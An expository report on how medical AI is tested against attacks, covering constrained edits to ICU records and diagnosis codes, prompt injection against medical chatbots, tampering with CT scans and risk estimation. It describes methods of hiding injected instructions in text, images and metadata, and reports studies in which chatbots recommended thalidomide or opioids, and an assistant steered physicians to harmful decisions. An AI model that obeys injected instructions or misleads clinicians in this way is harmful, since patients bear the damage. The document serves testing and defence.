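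A report of a black-box result should therefore include the test date and a list of the attacks used. A tester who keeps the images, surrogate models and code should be able to repeat the test with much less work when a stronger attack appears or the supplier updates the model.

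## Testing models that read patient records and clinical text

Limiting how much an attack can change each pixel's grey level works for X-rays because every pixel uses the same scale, and a small change to any pixel still leaves a possible X-ray. Such a limit doesn't suit patient records, which mix measurements with yes-or-no fields and diagnosis codes, and in which many entries depend on each other. It doesn't suit clinical notes either, because words have no numerical scale on which to make a small change. A white-box score for a model that reads records or notes can therefore overstate real-world risk if the attack produced patients who couldn't exist, or understate it if the attack missed edits that anyone could type.

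### Rules that a real record obeys

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), a paper on models for tabular data, describes three kinds of constraint on an altered record. Mutability constraints set which fields an attacker can change. Sex and height, for example, don't change during a hospital stay. Boundary constraints give each field a minimum and a maximum, so oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%. Relation constraints link fields. For example, an order for noradrenaline, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, implies a diagnosis such as shock.

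Researchers were slow to account for links between fields. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) found only one earlier attack on tabular models that did. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted 13 studies that accounted for which fields can change, what types and ranges of values they allow, and how they are linked. Even the simplest rule, that some fields must not change, needs checking. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) generated 6,513 altered records from one non-medical dataset for each combination of attack and model, and counted how many changed a person's race, sex or marital status.

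### One gradient step on an ICU record

The next example is an invented score that predicts death in intensive care from seven fields. It works like the earlier deterioration score, but it rescales each field's range to 0–1 and subtracts 0.75 from the weighted sum. The alarm again sounds at 50%. The patient in this example later died. The attack is FGSM with a budget of 0.1, so it can change each field by up to a tenth of its range.

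| Field (range) | Weight | Original | After FGSM | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (0 female, 1 male) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Height (140–200 cm) | −0.5 | 176 | 182 | 176 |
| Systolic blood pressure (60–200 mmHg) | −2.0 | 88 | 102 | 102 |
| Oxygen saturation (80–100%) | −1.0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
| Lactate (0–10 mmol/L) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Noradrenaline running (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
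| Shock diagnosis (0 or 1) | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | | 0.70 | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Probability of death | | 67% | 47% | 54% |

FGSM turns off the alarm, but the altered record lists the patient's sex as 90% male, his height as 6 cm greater than before he entered intensive care, and his oxygen saturation as 101%. The hospital's software should never accept this record, so the attack shouldn't count as a success.

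The repair freezes sex and height, caps oxygen saturation at 100% and rounds the yes-or-no fields to the nearest whole value. These rules remove about a third of the attack's effect, and the alarm sounds again. For a linear score with these fields frozen, the repaired record is also the worst valid one within the budget, so the attack has failed. If a repaired record fails to fool a neural network, that is much weaker evidence, because another valid record might still succeed. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* therefore penalises broken constraints during the search, steering the attack towards valid records from the start.

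The budget itself is also wrong for this record. Nobody can delete a tenth of a diagnosis, but a person with access can delete all of it. A more natural budget counts whole edits:

| Edit to the original record | Fields changed | Probability of death | Passes the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shock diagnosis | 1 | 43% | No, noradrenaline has no diagnosis |
| Delete the diagnosis and the drug | 2 | 31% | Yes |
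| Change lactate from 4.0 to 1.6 | 1 | 49.5% | Yes |

The attack still works, because the third edit turns off the alarm by changing one laboratory value to another ordinary value. This is the easiest plausible attack, but the original budget excluded it because the change covers 24% of the field's range. The same budget allowed a record that no real patient could have.

Whether anyone could make a particular edit to a patient record depends on the threat model. A billing clerk may be able to alter diagnoses but not laboratory results. Deleting a drug order might require access to a second system, and the infusion pump would still show the drug running.

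Stricter rules can also reject real patients. A rule that patients with shock must have a lactate above 2 mmol/L would block the third edit, but it would also exclude patients whose lactate had fallen with treatment. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, badly specified constraints can let invalid records through or narrow the search too much. A tester can check for the second problem by running the rules on unaltered records before any attack, and rules that reject 8% of real patients, for example, need fixing.

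Some researchers try to learn the links between fields instead of writing rules for them. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) maps each record into a continuous space that captures how fields vary together, and runs the gradient attack there. This saves a lot of work, but according to the 2025 review, generative models of tabular data often struggle to enforce complex dependencies. A learned map might capture that noradrenaline and shock usually occur together but still allow records with one and not the other.

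### Attacks built for diagnosis codes

In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2022) attacked three research models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from a patient's past diagnosis codes. They capped the number of edits the attack could make. They argued that an attacker would see a model's score but not its weights, because companies train such models on private data and sell them as cloud services. Their test data came from insurance claims, with at most 20 visits per patient.

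MedAttacker could replace up to five codes per patient, each with another from the same diagnostic category. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose which visit and code to attack. For each code, it then tried up to ten substitutes and kept the one that changed the model's score most. Five replacements can take 50 queries, not counting the repeated trials used for learning. The table shows the share of test patients whose prediction the attack made wrong, with the range across the three models. The last two columns compare MedAttacker with LAVA, an earlier white-box attack, on the only model Ye and colleagues tested with both.

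| Disease | Random edits | MedAttacker | MedAttacker on Retain | White-box attack on Retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.4–1.6% | 3.5–23.1% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Kidney disease | 0.6–1.9% | 8.8–21.9% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Dementia | 0.7–1.7% | 4.4–26.8% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

These rates are far below the near-total failure rates common in white-box tests on images. Ye and colleagues divide by the whole test set, and dividing by only the patients whom the model had classified correctly would give higher rates. Even so, five edits of this kind did not change most patients' predictions.

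The dementia row suggests that a white-box score may not be the worst case. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, but a code can only be replaced whole, so the gradient may poorly predict how the replacement changes the model's score. An attack that makes the replacement and checks the new score avoids this problem. Knowing the weights may therefore help less with codes than with pixels, and a white-box attack that relies on gradients can miss errors that simple trial and error finds.

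In one example, three replacements lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them changed lumbago, which is lower back pain, to cervical syndrome, which affects the neck. Ye and colleagues say the record still looks reasonable because both codes belong to the same category, but a doctor who knew the patient might well notice the change.

In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) criticised only counting edits, because some codes change a patient's history much more than others. Their attack could add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes, as long as a neural network rated the new history at least 0.90 similar to the old one. The attack chose added and replacement codes from related codes that often occur together in real records, which should prevent a record from listing both type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

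They used the records of 77,809 patients from one university medical centre to train and test four models that predict how soon a patient will develop acute kidney injury. They measured concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. As with AUC, guessing gives 0.5. Most of the 3,549 patients whose records they attacked were "censored", meaning their records ended without an observed kidney injury. The last two columns cover a separate test on only the patients who developed a kidney injury.

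| Model | All patients, no attack | Random edits | SurvAttack | Injured patients only, no attack | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The apparently total failure, a fall from 0.71 to 0.08, required an attacker with a lot of access and information. SurvAttack edited the whole group's records, lowering predicted times for censored patients and raising them for many of the others. It also sorted the injured patients by when their injuries happened, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that early clinical judgement could supply a rough order. They call the attack black-box, although it uses the outcomes. For CoxCC and DeepSurv, most of the fall came from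 reversing the predicted order of censored and injured patients, and the fall among injured patients alone was much smaller.

The code SurvAttack added most often was 410 (heart attack), which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. Heart attacks do raise the risk of kidney injury, so the addition makes statistical sense, but a cardiologist would be startled to find one in the history of a patient who had never had one. The similarity score came from a network first trained to predict survival, and a change that is small by that score may be large to a doctor.

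Like most of the imaging tests, both studies attacked research models rather than products in use. Their results also depend heavily on which edits the tester allows.

### A questionnaire with 247 plausibility rules

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* spelled out the rules more fully. It tested six white-box attacks on a system that chooses up to eight questions for each person and then predicts whether they will die within four years. The data came from a US household health survey, and the test used 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly.

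The study describes 247 rules on matters such as normal ranges and pregnancy. If an attack changes a man's record to say he is pregnant, the repair reverses the change. If it adds severe chronic lung disease to a non-smoker's record, the repair changes the patient to a former smoker or the disease to mild. Attack success rates, averaged over seven attack budgets, ranged from 33.1% for FGSM to 64.7% for AutoAttack.

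Those averages are hard to use because the largest budget lets any field take any value. The system scales each field from −1 to 1, and the budgets run from 0.1 to 2.0. At the smallest budget, which allows a change of about three years in age, between 18% and 37% of attacks succeeded. That range is a better estimate of what modest changes can do, but it doesn't account for how an attacker would obtain the gradients or change the age in a patient's record.

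The headline 97.6% success rate in producing plausible patients means that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check on ranges, not that a clinician reviewed the altered patients and found 97.6% of them believable. Some of the plausibility rules concern glucose and blood pressure, but neither appears in the study's list of 50 inputs. Another rule requires correlations between fields to stay near their expected values, but correlations are measured across a group, so it can't show whether one person's answers make sense together.

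The repairs also show that a record can describe a plausible person even when the change from the original is implausible. In one example, the attack lowers a 25-year-old's body mass index from 35 to 18, and the repair raises it to 22.5. That value is common among 25-year-olds, but someone 175 cm tall would have to lose about 38 kg to reach it from 35, and anyone comparing the answer with an earlier visit would see the difference. A clinic that keeps past records can make this check, which these rules lack, but an online questionnaire for new patients may have no earlier answers to compare.

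The study doesn't report success rates without the rules, so readers can't tell how much the rules hindered the attacks. A future test could easily report rates with and without them, as the ICU example does.

### Distortions that are already in the codes

All of these attacks start from a record that the tester treats as correct, but coded records often aren't. A doctor may choose a vague code to save time, or one striking diagnosis may crowd out others. *The Ontological Attack Surface*, a July 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, argues that security tests should start with these distortions because an attacker could deliberately make them worse.

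The preprint's evidence comes from three sources. In a simulation of 1,000 artificial patients, a small change that persisted and slowly grew raised total error from 0.31 to 2.94, while one large change raised it only to 0.39. The preprint attributes the difference to feedback, in which altered data affect later data. In 275 real hospital admissions, 31.2% of code assignments were "unspecified". Data from 23 primary-care practices suggested that the code for COVID-19 can overshadow others.

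Only the simulation includes an attack. The real records show that the distortions exist, but not that someone could steer them or that a deployed model would fail. The simulation's main result is still worth testing elsewhere, because white-box tests with FGSM and PGD alter one finished input and measure one output. Their scores don't measure the effects of slow changes that feed back into the record over months.

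The preprint also proposes a defence in which a hospital could monitor aggregate figures, such as the monthly share of unspecified codes, and investigate when they shift. This doesn't require access to individual patients' records, but it wouldn't catch someone who edits one patient's lactate value.

### Prompt injection in clinical language models

A language model that answers medical questions receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any attached documents as text. It cannot always tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are only information. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by adding their own instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that an attacker can hide the instruction in invisible characters, blank space, image files or a file's metadata.

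The attacker may type the instruction directly or use what researchers call indirect injection, leaving it where the model will read it later. A model that summarises referrals reads letters from outside clinics, and a model that answers patients' questions may search the web. The threat model therefore has to include everyone who can write text that reaches the model, even people with no account on the hospital's systems.

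Writing an adversarial prompt requires no gradients and may require no programming. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) notes that ordinary users of forums such as Reddit have written prompts that get past commercial models' safeguards. In its tests with real patient data on three medical tasks, both open-source and proprietary models were vulnerable to manipulation.

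### The Korean study of 216 conversations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) reports the best-known recent test. Lee, Jun and colleagues, a Korean team, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. Each had a target, such as getting the model to recommend red ginseng for diabetes, an opioid for a headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

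Each conversation used a scripted patient and had six turns: a complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, a recommendation, a question about safety and some follow-up advice. In half of them, software added a hidden instruction to the patient's message at the third turn. Some instructions used details of the patient's case to make the target treatment seem suitable, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The team ran each scenario three times per model with the instruction and three times without it, for a total of 12 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 conversations. The main measure was unsafe advice at the fourth turn.

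| Model | Unsafe at turn 4 | Still unsafe at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

The 94.4% covers only the 108 of 216 conversations that contained an injected instruction. In the other 108, the models gave the unsafe advice four times, so the instruction clearly caused nearly all of it at turn 4. Its effect at turn 6 is less clear for opioids, where 18 of 36 injected conversations still contained the unsafe advice, but so did 10 of 36 controls, in a milder form. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reported that the manipulation persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, but the paper's figure for Claude-3-haiku is 38.9%.

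The paper also seems to have swapped two denominators. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level of harm and 42 of 45 at the next level down. But it lists five scenarios at the highest level, which makes 45 conversations, and four at the next, which makes 36. Claude-3-haiku's refusals are consistent with a swap, since it resisted thalidomide three times and opioids for coughs three times. The success rate for the most harmful advice is therefore probably 42 of 45, or 93.3%, slightly above the published 91.7%.

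The 95% Wilson interval for 102 successes in 108 runs is 88% to 97%, but that range is too narrow because the runs repeat the same scripts. The study covers 12 hand-picked situations, so the success rate for other medical questions could be quite different.

In October 2025, the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using only the thalidomide scenario, with five runs per model. This time, software simulating malicious code in the patient's browser added the instruction to the first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs on GPT-5 and Gemini and in four on Claude. In the remaining run, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the attack.

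Five successful attacks out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and four out of five with a rate as low as 38%. Even 38% would be far too high for advice about thalidomide, but the sample is too small for any useful comparison between the models. The results also can't show whether newer models are safer than older ones, because the team changed the attack as well as the models.

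### What a white-box score leaves out

Suppose a hospital tests a language model that sorts referral letters by urgency. A tester with access to the weights uses gradients to find harmful single-word replacements, limited to words of similar meaning, and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy. A clinic that wants its patients seen sooner could still put a hidden instruction in a letter, which the test didn't cover. The test score would therefore understate the hospital's risk, even though the clinic would need less access to the model than the tester had. White-box tests can also understate risk for models that read coded records, as the lactate edit and the dementia results suggest.

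Scripted dialogues, though, can make exposure look too high. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested how well medical language models handle altered inputs. Only 11 used situations that a clinician could plausibly meet in routine work. The reviewers put an earlier version of the Korean study and an earlier paper by Yang on medical language models among the 19 that didn't. They concluded that the current evidence can't support decisions about deploying models in clinical systems.

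Their definition of plausibility explains much of this result. They counted a study as plausible if a practising clinician might ask its question to support a decision, which automatically excluded hidden instructions meant to deceive the model. An attacker might still use such instructions, even though a clinician normally wouldn't. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues accept that stress tests are essential for finding technical failures, but say they serve a different purpose from tests of routine use. Their classification is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection won't happen, but much better evidence that its success rate can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary care.

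The Korean study's design gives more specific reasons for caution. Every attack began with the instruction already in the conversation, so 94.4% is the success rate once an attacker has placed it there. The models were general-purpose, without the filters or instructions that a clinical product might add, and no clinician took part in the conversations. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the simulated setting and the absence of clinicians. They also warn that later updates may change the results, and all six models now have successors.

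The browser attack also assumes an attacker who can rewrite messages on the patient's device. Like a vendor insider, that attacker could probably change the answer directly. Injection through a document is more worrying because the attacker may control only the document. The Korean team cites demonstrations of document injection elsewhere but didn't test it.

Some studies test for errors that could occur without an attacker. *Large study tests how AI large language models handle health misinformation*, a news report from February 2026, describes research in which leading models repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic clinical notes. Science-Based Medicine describes a study of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, which found that models were more likely to accept false claims written in a doctor's voice. An earlier Mount Sinai study, reported in Medical Economics'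 *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), found error rates of up to 83% in simulated cases without safeguards, and lower rates with a cautionary prompt. A wrong statement copied from an old note could have the same effect as a planted one, so a hospital has reason to test for these errors even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

A hospital can get a more relevant result by testing the product it plans to use. The tester adds a harmless instruction, such as one to mention a made-up clinic, to test documents and submits them the way documents normally reach the product, with its filters on. The same documents without the instruction serve as controls. Harada (2026), *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient*, is a good template from medical education. It compares clean inputs, ordinary noise, and direct and indirect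 injection with and without a defence. Harada presents the work as a robustness benchmark, "not as evidence of deployment readiness".

If none of 60 such documents changes the output, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of similar documents with similar instructions would change it. A determined attacker would write more effective instructions, so the hospital should also try several wordings and revise them after each failed attempt. In the final round, it should replace the harmless instruction with one that asks for a clinically wrong answer about an invented patient, because a model may obey one kind of instruction and ignore the other.

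## Following a wrong output to the patient

A hospital that knows how often an attack produces a wrong output still has to estimate how often that output would harm a patient. Suppose an attacker alters the chest X-ray of a man with pneumonia, and the X-ray goes to the invented cloud service described earlier, which moves suspected pneumonia up the radiologists' worklist. The service returns "normal", so his X-ray keeps its ordinary place in the queue. The attack harms him only if the alteration is still effective when the X-ray reaches the model and the mistake then goes unnoticed long enough to make his illness worse.

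### One X-ray from scanner to treatment

A scanner's workstation normally sends its images to a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores them and passes them to radiologists' screens. In *CT-GAN*, a study of tampering with CT scans, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe this layout using the technical literature and their own surveys of hospitals. The table adds the pneumonia service to this layout.

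| Step | What happens | What could remove the attack or the error |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The workstation takes the X-ray and sends it on | A digital signature, which exposes any later change to the file |
| Archive | The PACS stores the X-ray and supplies copies | A check of the signature, or a comparison with the scanner's copy |
| Preprocessing | Software resizes the image and adjusts its grey levels | The processing itself, if it blurs or rounds away small changes |
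| Model | The network returns a probability of pneumonia | A network that resists small changes |
| Threshold | Software turns the probability into a flag | A cut-off low enough that a reduced probability still raises the flag |
| Clinician | A radiologist reads the X-ray | Pneumonia that is still visible, or a mismatch with earlier X-rays |
| Treatment | The ward team decides what to do | Fever, low oxygen, blood tests, or a second look the next day |

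Where the attacker alters the image determines who sees the altered version. If the attacker alters it before it reaches the archive, both the radiologist and the model receive the altered version. If the attacker alters it between the archive and the model, the radiologist still sees the original, and someone could later find the tampering by comparing the two copies.

An attack that succeeds in a white-box test can fail at the threshold used in practice. Suppose the model gives the man's X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia and the attack lowers it to 35%. A test with a 50% cut-off records an error, but a service that flags everything above 20% would still flag him. If the output is logistic, like that of the earlier deterioration score, the attacker has to move the total by 2.2 to get from 90% to 50%, and by 3.6 to get from 90% to 20%. But the lower cut-off also makes false alarms easier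 to cause. Raising a healthy patient from 5% to 50% takes a move of 2.9, while raising them to 20% takes only 1.6. Testers should therefore use the product's real threshold and report missed cases and false alarms separately.

A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray that this service handles, so the wrong output makes the man wait longer. If the queue is 40 minutes long, the delay probably does little harm. If the queue is two days long, he could become dangerously ill before anyone looks at his X-ray. A different product might issue reports on "normal" X-rays without a human reader. The same wrong output would then remove the check most likely to catch it.

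### What preprocessing does to a small change

Most imaging studies alter the image just before it enters the network, after the software has resized it and adjusted its grey levels. Their success rates don't show whether the same change would still work if an attacker made it before those steps.

Suppose the original X-ray is 2,240 pixels square and the software shrinks it to 224 by averaging each block of 100 pixels. If an attacker changes each original pixel by 2 grey levels in a random direction, the changes in a block mostly cancel, leaving about 0.2. But if the attacker computes the gradient through the averaging step, all 100 pixels in a block have slopes with the same sign, so FGSM moves them together and the full 2 grey levels reach the model. Resizing is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who knows how the software does it, though it works better against one who guesses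 wrong. For example, if the software first crops the image by half a block in each direction, each of the model's pixels mixes four neighbouring blocks, which typically halves the change and shifts the pattern out of alignment.

Windowing maps a chosen range of raw brightness values onto the greys from black to white. An X-ray might have 4,096 raw values, while the model receives 256. A raw change of 8 becomes one grey level in a window 2,048 values wide and four in a window 512 wide, so a narrow window can strengthen an attack. Any pixel well outside the window turns black or white and loses the change. After rounding to whole grey levels, a raw change of 4 in the wide window moves about half the pixels by a full level and leaves the others alone, so the average change stays the same.

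Lossless compression preserves every pixel and therefore every attack, but ordinary JPEG compression discards detail. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Random changes of 2 grey levels per pixel alter each strength by about 2. At a quality setting of 50, the standard steps range from 10 to 121, and many of the finer patterns in a smooth image have strengths near zero, so most of the change rounds away. At a quality of 95, the steps range from about 1 to 12, so much more of the change survives. Brightening a whole block by 2 grey levels raises the strength of only one pattern, by 16. That equals that pattern's standard step at quality 50, so this change survives even the heavier compression.

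There are fewer measurements of real images than calculations like these. The ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues found that printing and scanning badly weakened adversarial changes, but hospitals rarely print an X-ray before a model reads it. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested altered mammograms at two sizes, and they fooled a model about equally often at both. The study doesn't show whether an altered image still fools the model after being resized, because the researchers generated a separate set of altered images for each size.

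A supplier could test its own product by taking images on which a white-box attack succeeded, passing them through a test copy of the hospital's archive and preprocessing, and counting how many still fool the model. If 40 out of 100 do, these steps have stopped 60% of attacks that did not account for them. The supplier should then repeat the attack with the gradient computed through the same operations, as in the earlier tests of defences.

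### Replacing the image in the archive

Someone who can write to the archive could swap in another patient's X-ray or redraw part of the image to show a different disease, so they don't need a small change.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 how an attacker could intercept its CT scans. One night they waited for the cleaning staff to open the doors, went to the CT scanner's room, and took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the archive network. They hid the device under a floor panel and could control it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, they found that the network carried the images unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

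The researchers altered the scans with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other, one to create fake images and the other to spot them. One GAN learned to fill a small cube of lung with a cancerous nodule and another to fill it with healthy-looking tissue. The training data were public, and each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. Three radiologists then read 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had a false nodule and missed it in 94% of those whose cancer had been erased. After the researchers told them about the tampering, their error rates were still 60% and 87%. A lung-screening model misdiagnosed every altered scan.

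The study tested only three radiologists, so those percentages could be quite different for others, and one hospital's network in 2019 is weak evidence about hospitals today. The study matters here mainly because the attack fooled both people and software. High robust accuracy would not protect against this attack. A model that perfectly resisted small pixel changes would still report the false nodule, because the altered scan does show one.

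A digital signature added at the scanner would expose a false nodule and a change of 2 grey levels equally well, if the viewer and the model both refuse files that fail the check. It wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the scanner's workstation and could alter images before they were signed. Mirsky and colleagues found that hospitals didn't commonly encrypt traffic inside their imaging networks, partly because old equipment couldn't handle it. Old equipment would probably be an obstacle to signatures too.

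### How often clinicians notice

Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch a conventional adversarial image, because the findings in the picture haven't changed and no longer match the model's answer. The argument is sensible, but they didn't test it. Instead, they used GANs to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it, changes they considered harder to detect. The altered versions changed their model's answer on 251 of 363 images (69.1%) that it had classified correctly. Removing cancer changed the answer on 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so on 209 of 319.

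Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, in sets with equal numbers of both. Between two of these sets, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them.

| Reader's experience | Fakes identified, before and after the examples | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
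| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

The 29–71% detection rate that Zhou and colleagues report is the share of fakes that readers identified before they saw the examples (first column). It is only meaningful alongside the share of real images they failed to recognise (last column). The least experienced reader identified 44% of the fakes but also failed to recognise 39% of the real images, which is little better than guessing. The examples helped two readers find more fakes, but one of them then rejected many more real images.

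The best reader caught 71% of fakes and wrongly called about 6% of real images fake. In ordinary work, fakes are presumably very rare. If one image in 10,000 were fake, the same performance would produce more than 800 false alarms for each fake caught. A hospital couldn't investigate that many, so it would need a technical check such as a signature. The readers were also judging authenticity rather than making diagnoses, and they saw images at well below their original resolution.

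In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, 17 radiologists from six countries reviewed 264 X-rays, according to Lapid's Reuters report. Half of the X-rays were entirely synthetic, made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, another image generator. Only 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%, 95% Wilson interval 22–64%) noticed AI-generated images unprompted. After the researchers told them that some images were synthetic, the radiologists sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task.

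Those unprompted readers had 132 chances to become suspicious, so 41% probably overstates how often someone would notice a single fake in a normal day's work. But a radiologist on a ward could compare a suspicious X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and Zhou and colleagues expect such records to expose images that someone has replaced entirely.

Clinicians who use a conversational assistant face a different problem, because the assistant can generate arguments for its answer. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted in October, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised neurocritical care cases. Each physician used the same model under two hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and one towards harmful ones.

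| | Helpful instruction | Hostile instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians suspected steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians showed no clear advantage.

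This experiment tested a hostile assistant, so it is closer to prompt injection than to a perturbed input such as an altered X-ray. An altered X-ray produces one wrong label, while a hostile assistant can also answer a doctor's doubts and suggest a plausible reason to ignore a blood test. The 49% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a radiologist accepts a false "normal". It is better evidence about the common assurance that a doctor always makes the final decision, because making that decision gave these physicians little protection.

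For the man with pneumonia, a hospital needs to know how often radiologists miss visible disease when the model labels the X-ray "normal". None of these studies measured that, but it is fairly easy to test. Because a small adversarial change leaves the X-ray looking the same, the hospital can use ordinary archived X-rays without attacking the model. It can show them to radiologists with some of the model's answers replaced by wrong ones, and compare the miss rate with the rate for the same X-rays when the answers are right. Different radiologists should read the two versions, so that nobody reads an X-ray they remember.

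### A risk calculation with invented numbers

The steps can be combined into a rough estimate of serious harm per year:

harm per year = cases × attempt rate × access × success × not caught × harm

Each factor applies to whatever remains after the previous one. All of the values below are invented.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | X-rays the service reads in a year | 100,000 |
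| Attempt rate | Share that someone tries to alter | 1 in 10,000 |
| Access | Share of attempts that get an altered image to the model | 10% |
| Success | Share of those that produce the wrong output | 95% |
| Not caught | Share of wrong outputs that nobody corrects in time | 20% |
| Harm | Share of uncorrected errors that seriously harm the patient | 10% |

One of the 10 attempts each year reaches the model. Multiplying by the last three factors gives 0.019 serious harms a year, or about one every 53 years.

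Now suppose that the supplier trains a more robust network and the attack's success rate falls from 95% to 20%. The estimate falls to 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years. That is a 4.75-fold improvement, and a paper on the new network could fairly call it large. But nobody knows the attempt rate. If it could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand, the estimates look like this:

| Attempt rate | Success 95% | Success 20% |
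|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00019 a year | 0.00004 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19 a year | 0.04 a year |

The estimated risk varies by a factor of 1,000 depending on the attempt rate. A hospital with the robust network and many attackers would face about 210 times as much risk as one with the fragile network and few attackers. Refining the white-box test can't narrow that range, because the test doesn't measure how often people will attempt an attack. Its result belongs in the success row only if the attacker has the weights. For other attackers, the tester needs a success rate from a black-box test.

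The calculation is much more useful for comparing protections, because the unknown attempt rate cancels out. The robust network divides the risk by 4.75. If signed images cut access from 10% to 1%, they divide it by 10. A second reader who halves the share of uncaught errors divides it by 2, and also catches mistakes unrelated to attacks. A hospital could rank these options without knowing the attempt rate, but would need it to decide whether any of them was worth its cost.

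Even the 4.75-fold improvement assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who can try five times against the robust network, with an independent 20% chance each time, succeeds at least once in 67% of cases. If that attacker would almost always succeed against the fragile network, the improvement shrinks to about 1.5-fold. An attacker with write access to the archive might replace the image instead of making small changes to it, and the robust network offers no protection against that.

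### Why device security rates exploitability

Engineers can often estimate the rate of ordinary faults in a medical device from testing or past use. But the US Food and Drug Administration's February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends that manufacturers assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could make use of a weakness, and keep this assessment separate from the usual safety assessment.

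One reason is the lack of data. FDA listed several serious device vulnerabilities on a web page it maintained in 2021, and said it knew of no injuries linked to them and no deliberate targeting of devices in clinical use. An attack rate calculated from that record would be zero, and using zero in the formula above would be reckless. As with attacks on clinical models, attacks on devices may have gone unreported because nobody recognised them.

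A second reason is that attackers look for rare faults and repeat them. FDA gives the example of a software fault that engineers accept because it appears only occasionally in normal use. An attacker who finds the trigger can produce the fault continuously. Similarly, FGSM looks for input changes that cause errors, which random noise would find only by chance. FDA also expects exploitation to get easier over a device's life, so if a hired tester can exploit a weakness today, more attackers will probably be able to do so later.

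In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, FDA accepts either a reasonable worst-case estimate or a value of one when a probability is unknown. In the invented calculation, if an attempt on a patient is certain, his chance of serious harm is about 1 in 500 with the fragile network and 1 in 2,500 with the robust one. But FDA suggests using a scoring system instead, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor then considers the exploitability score together with how badly a patient could be hurt.

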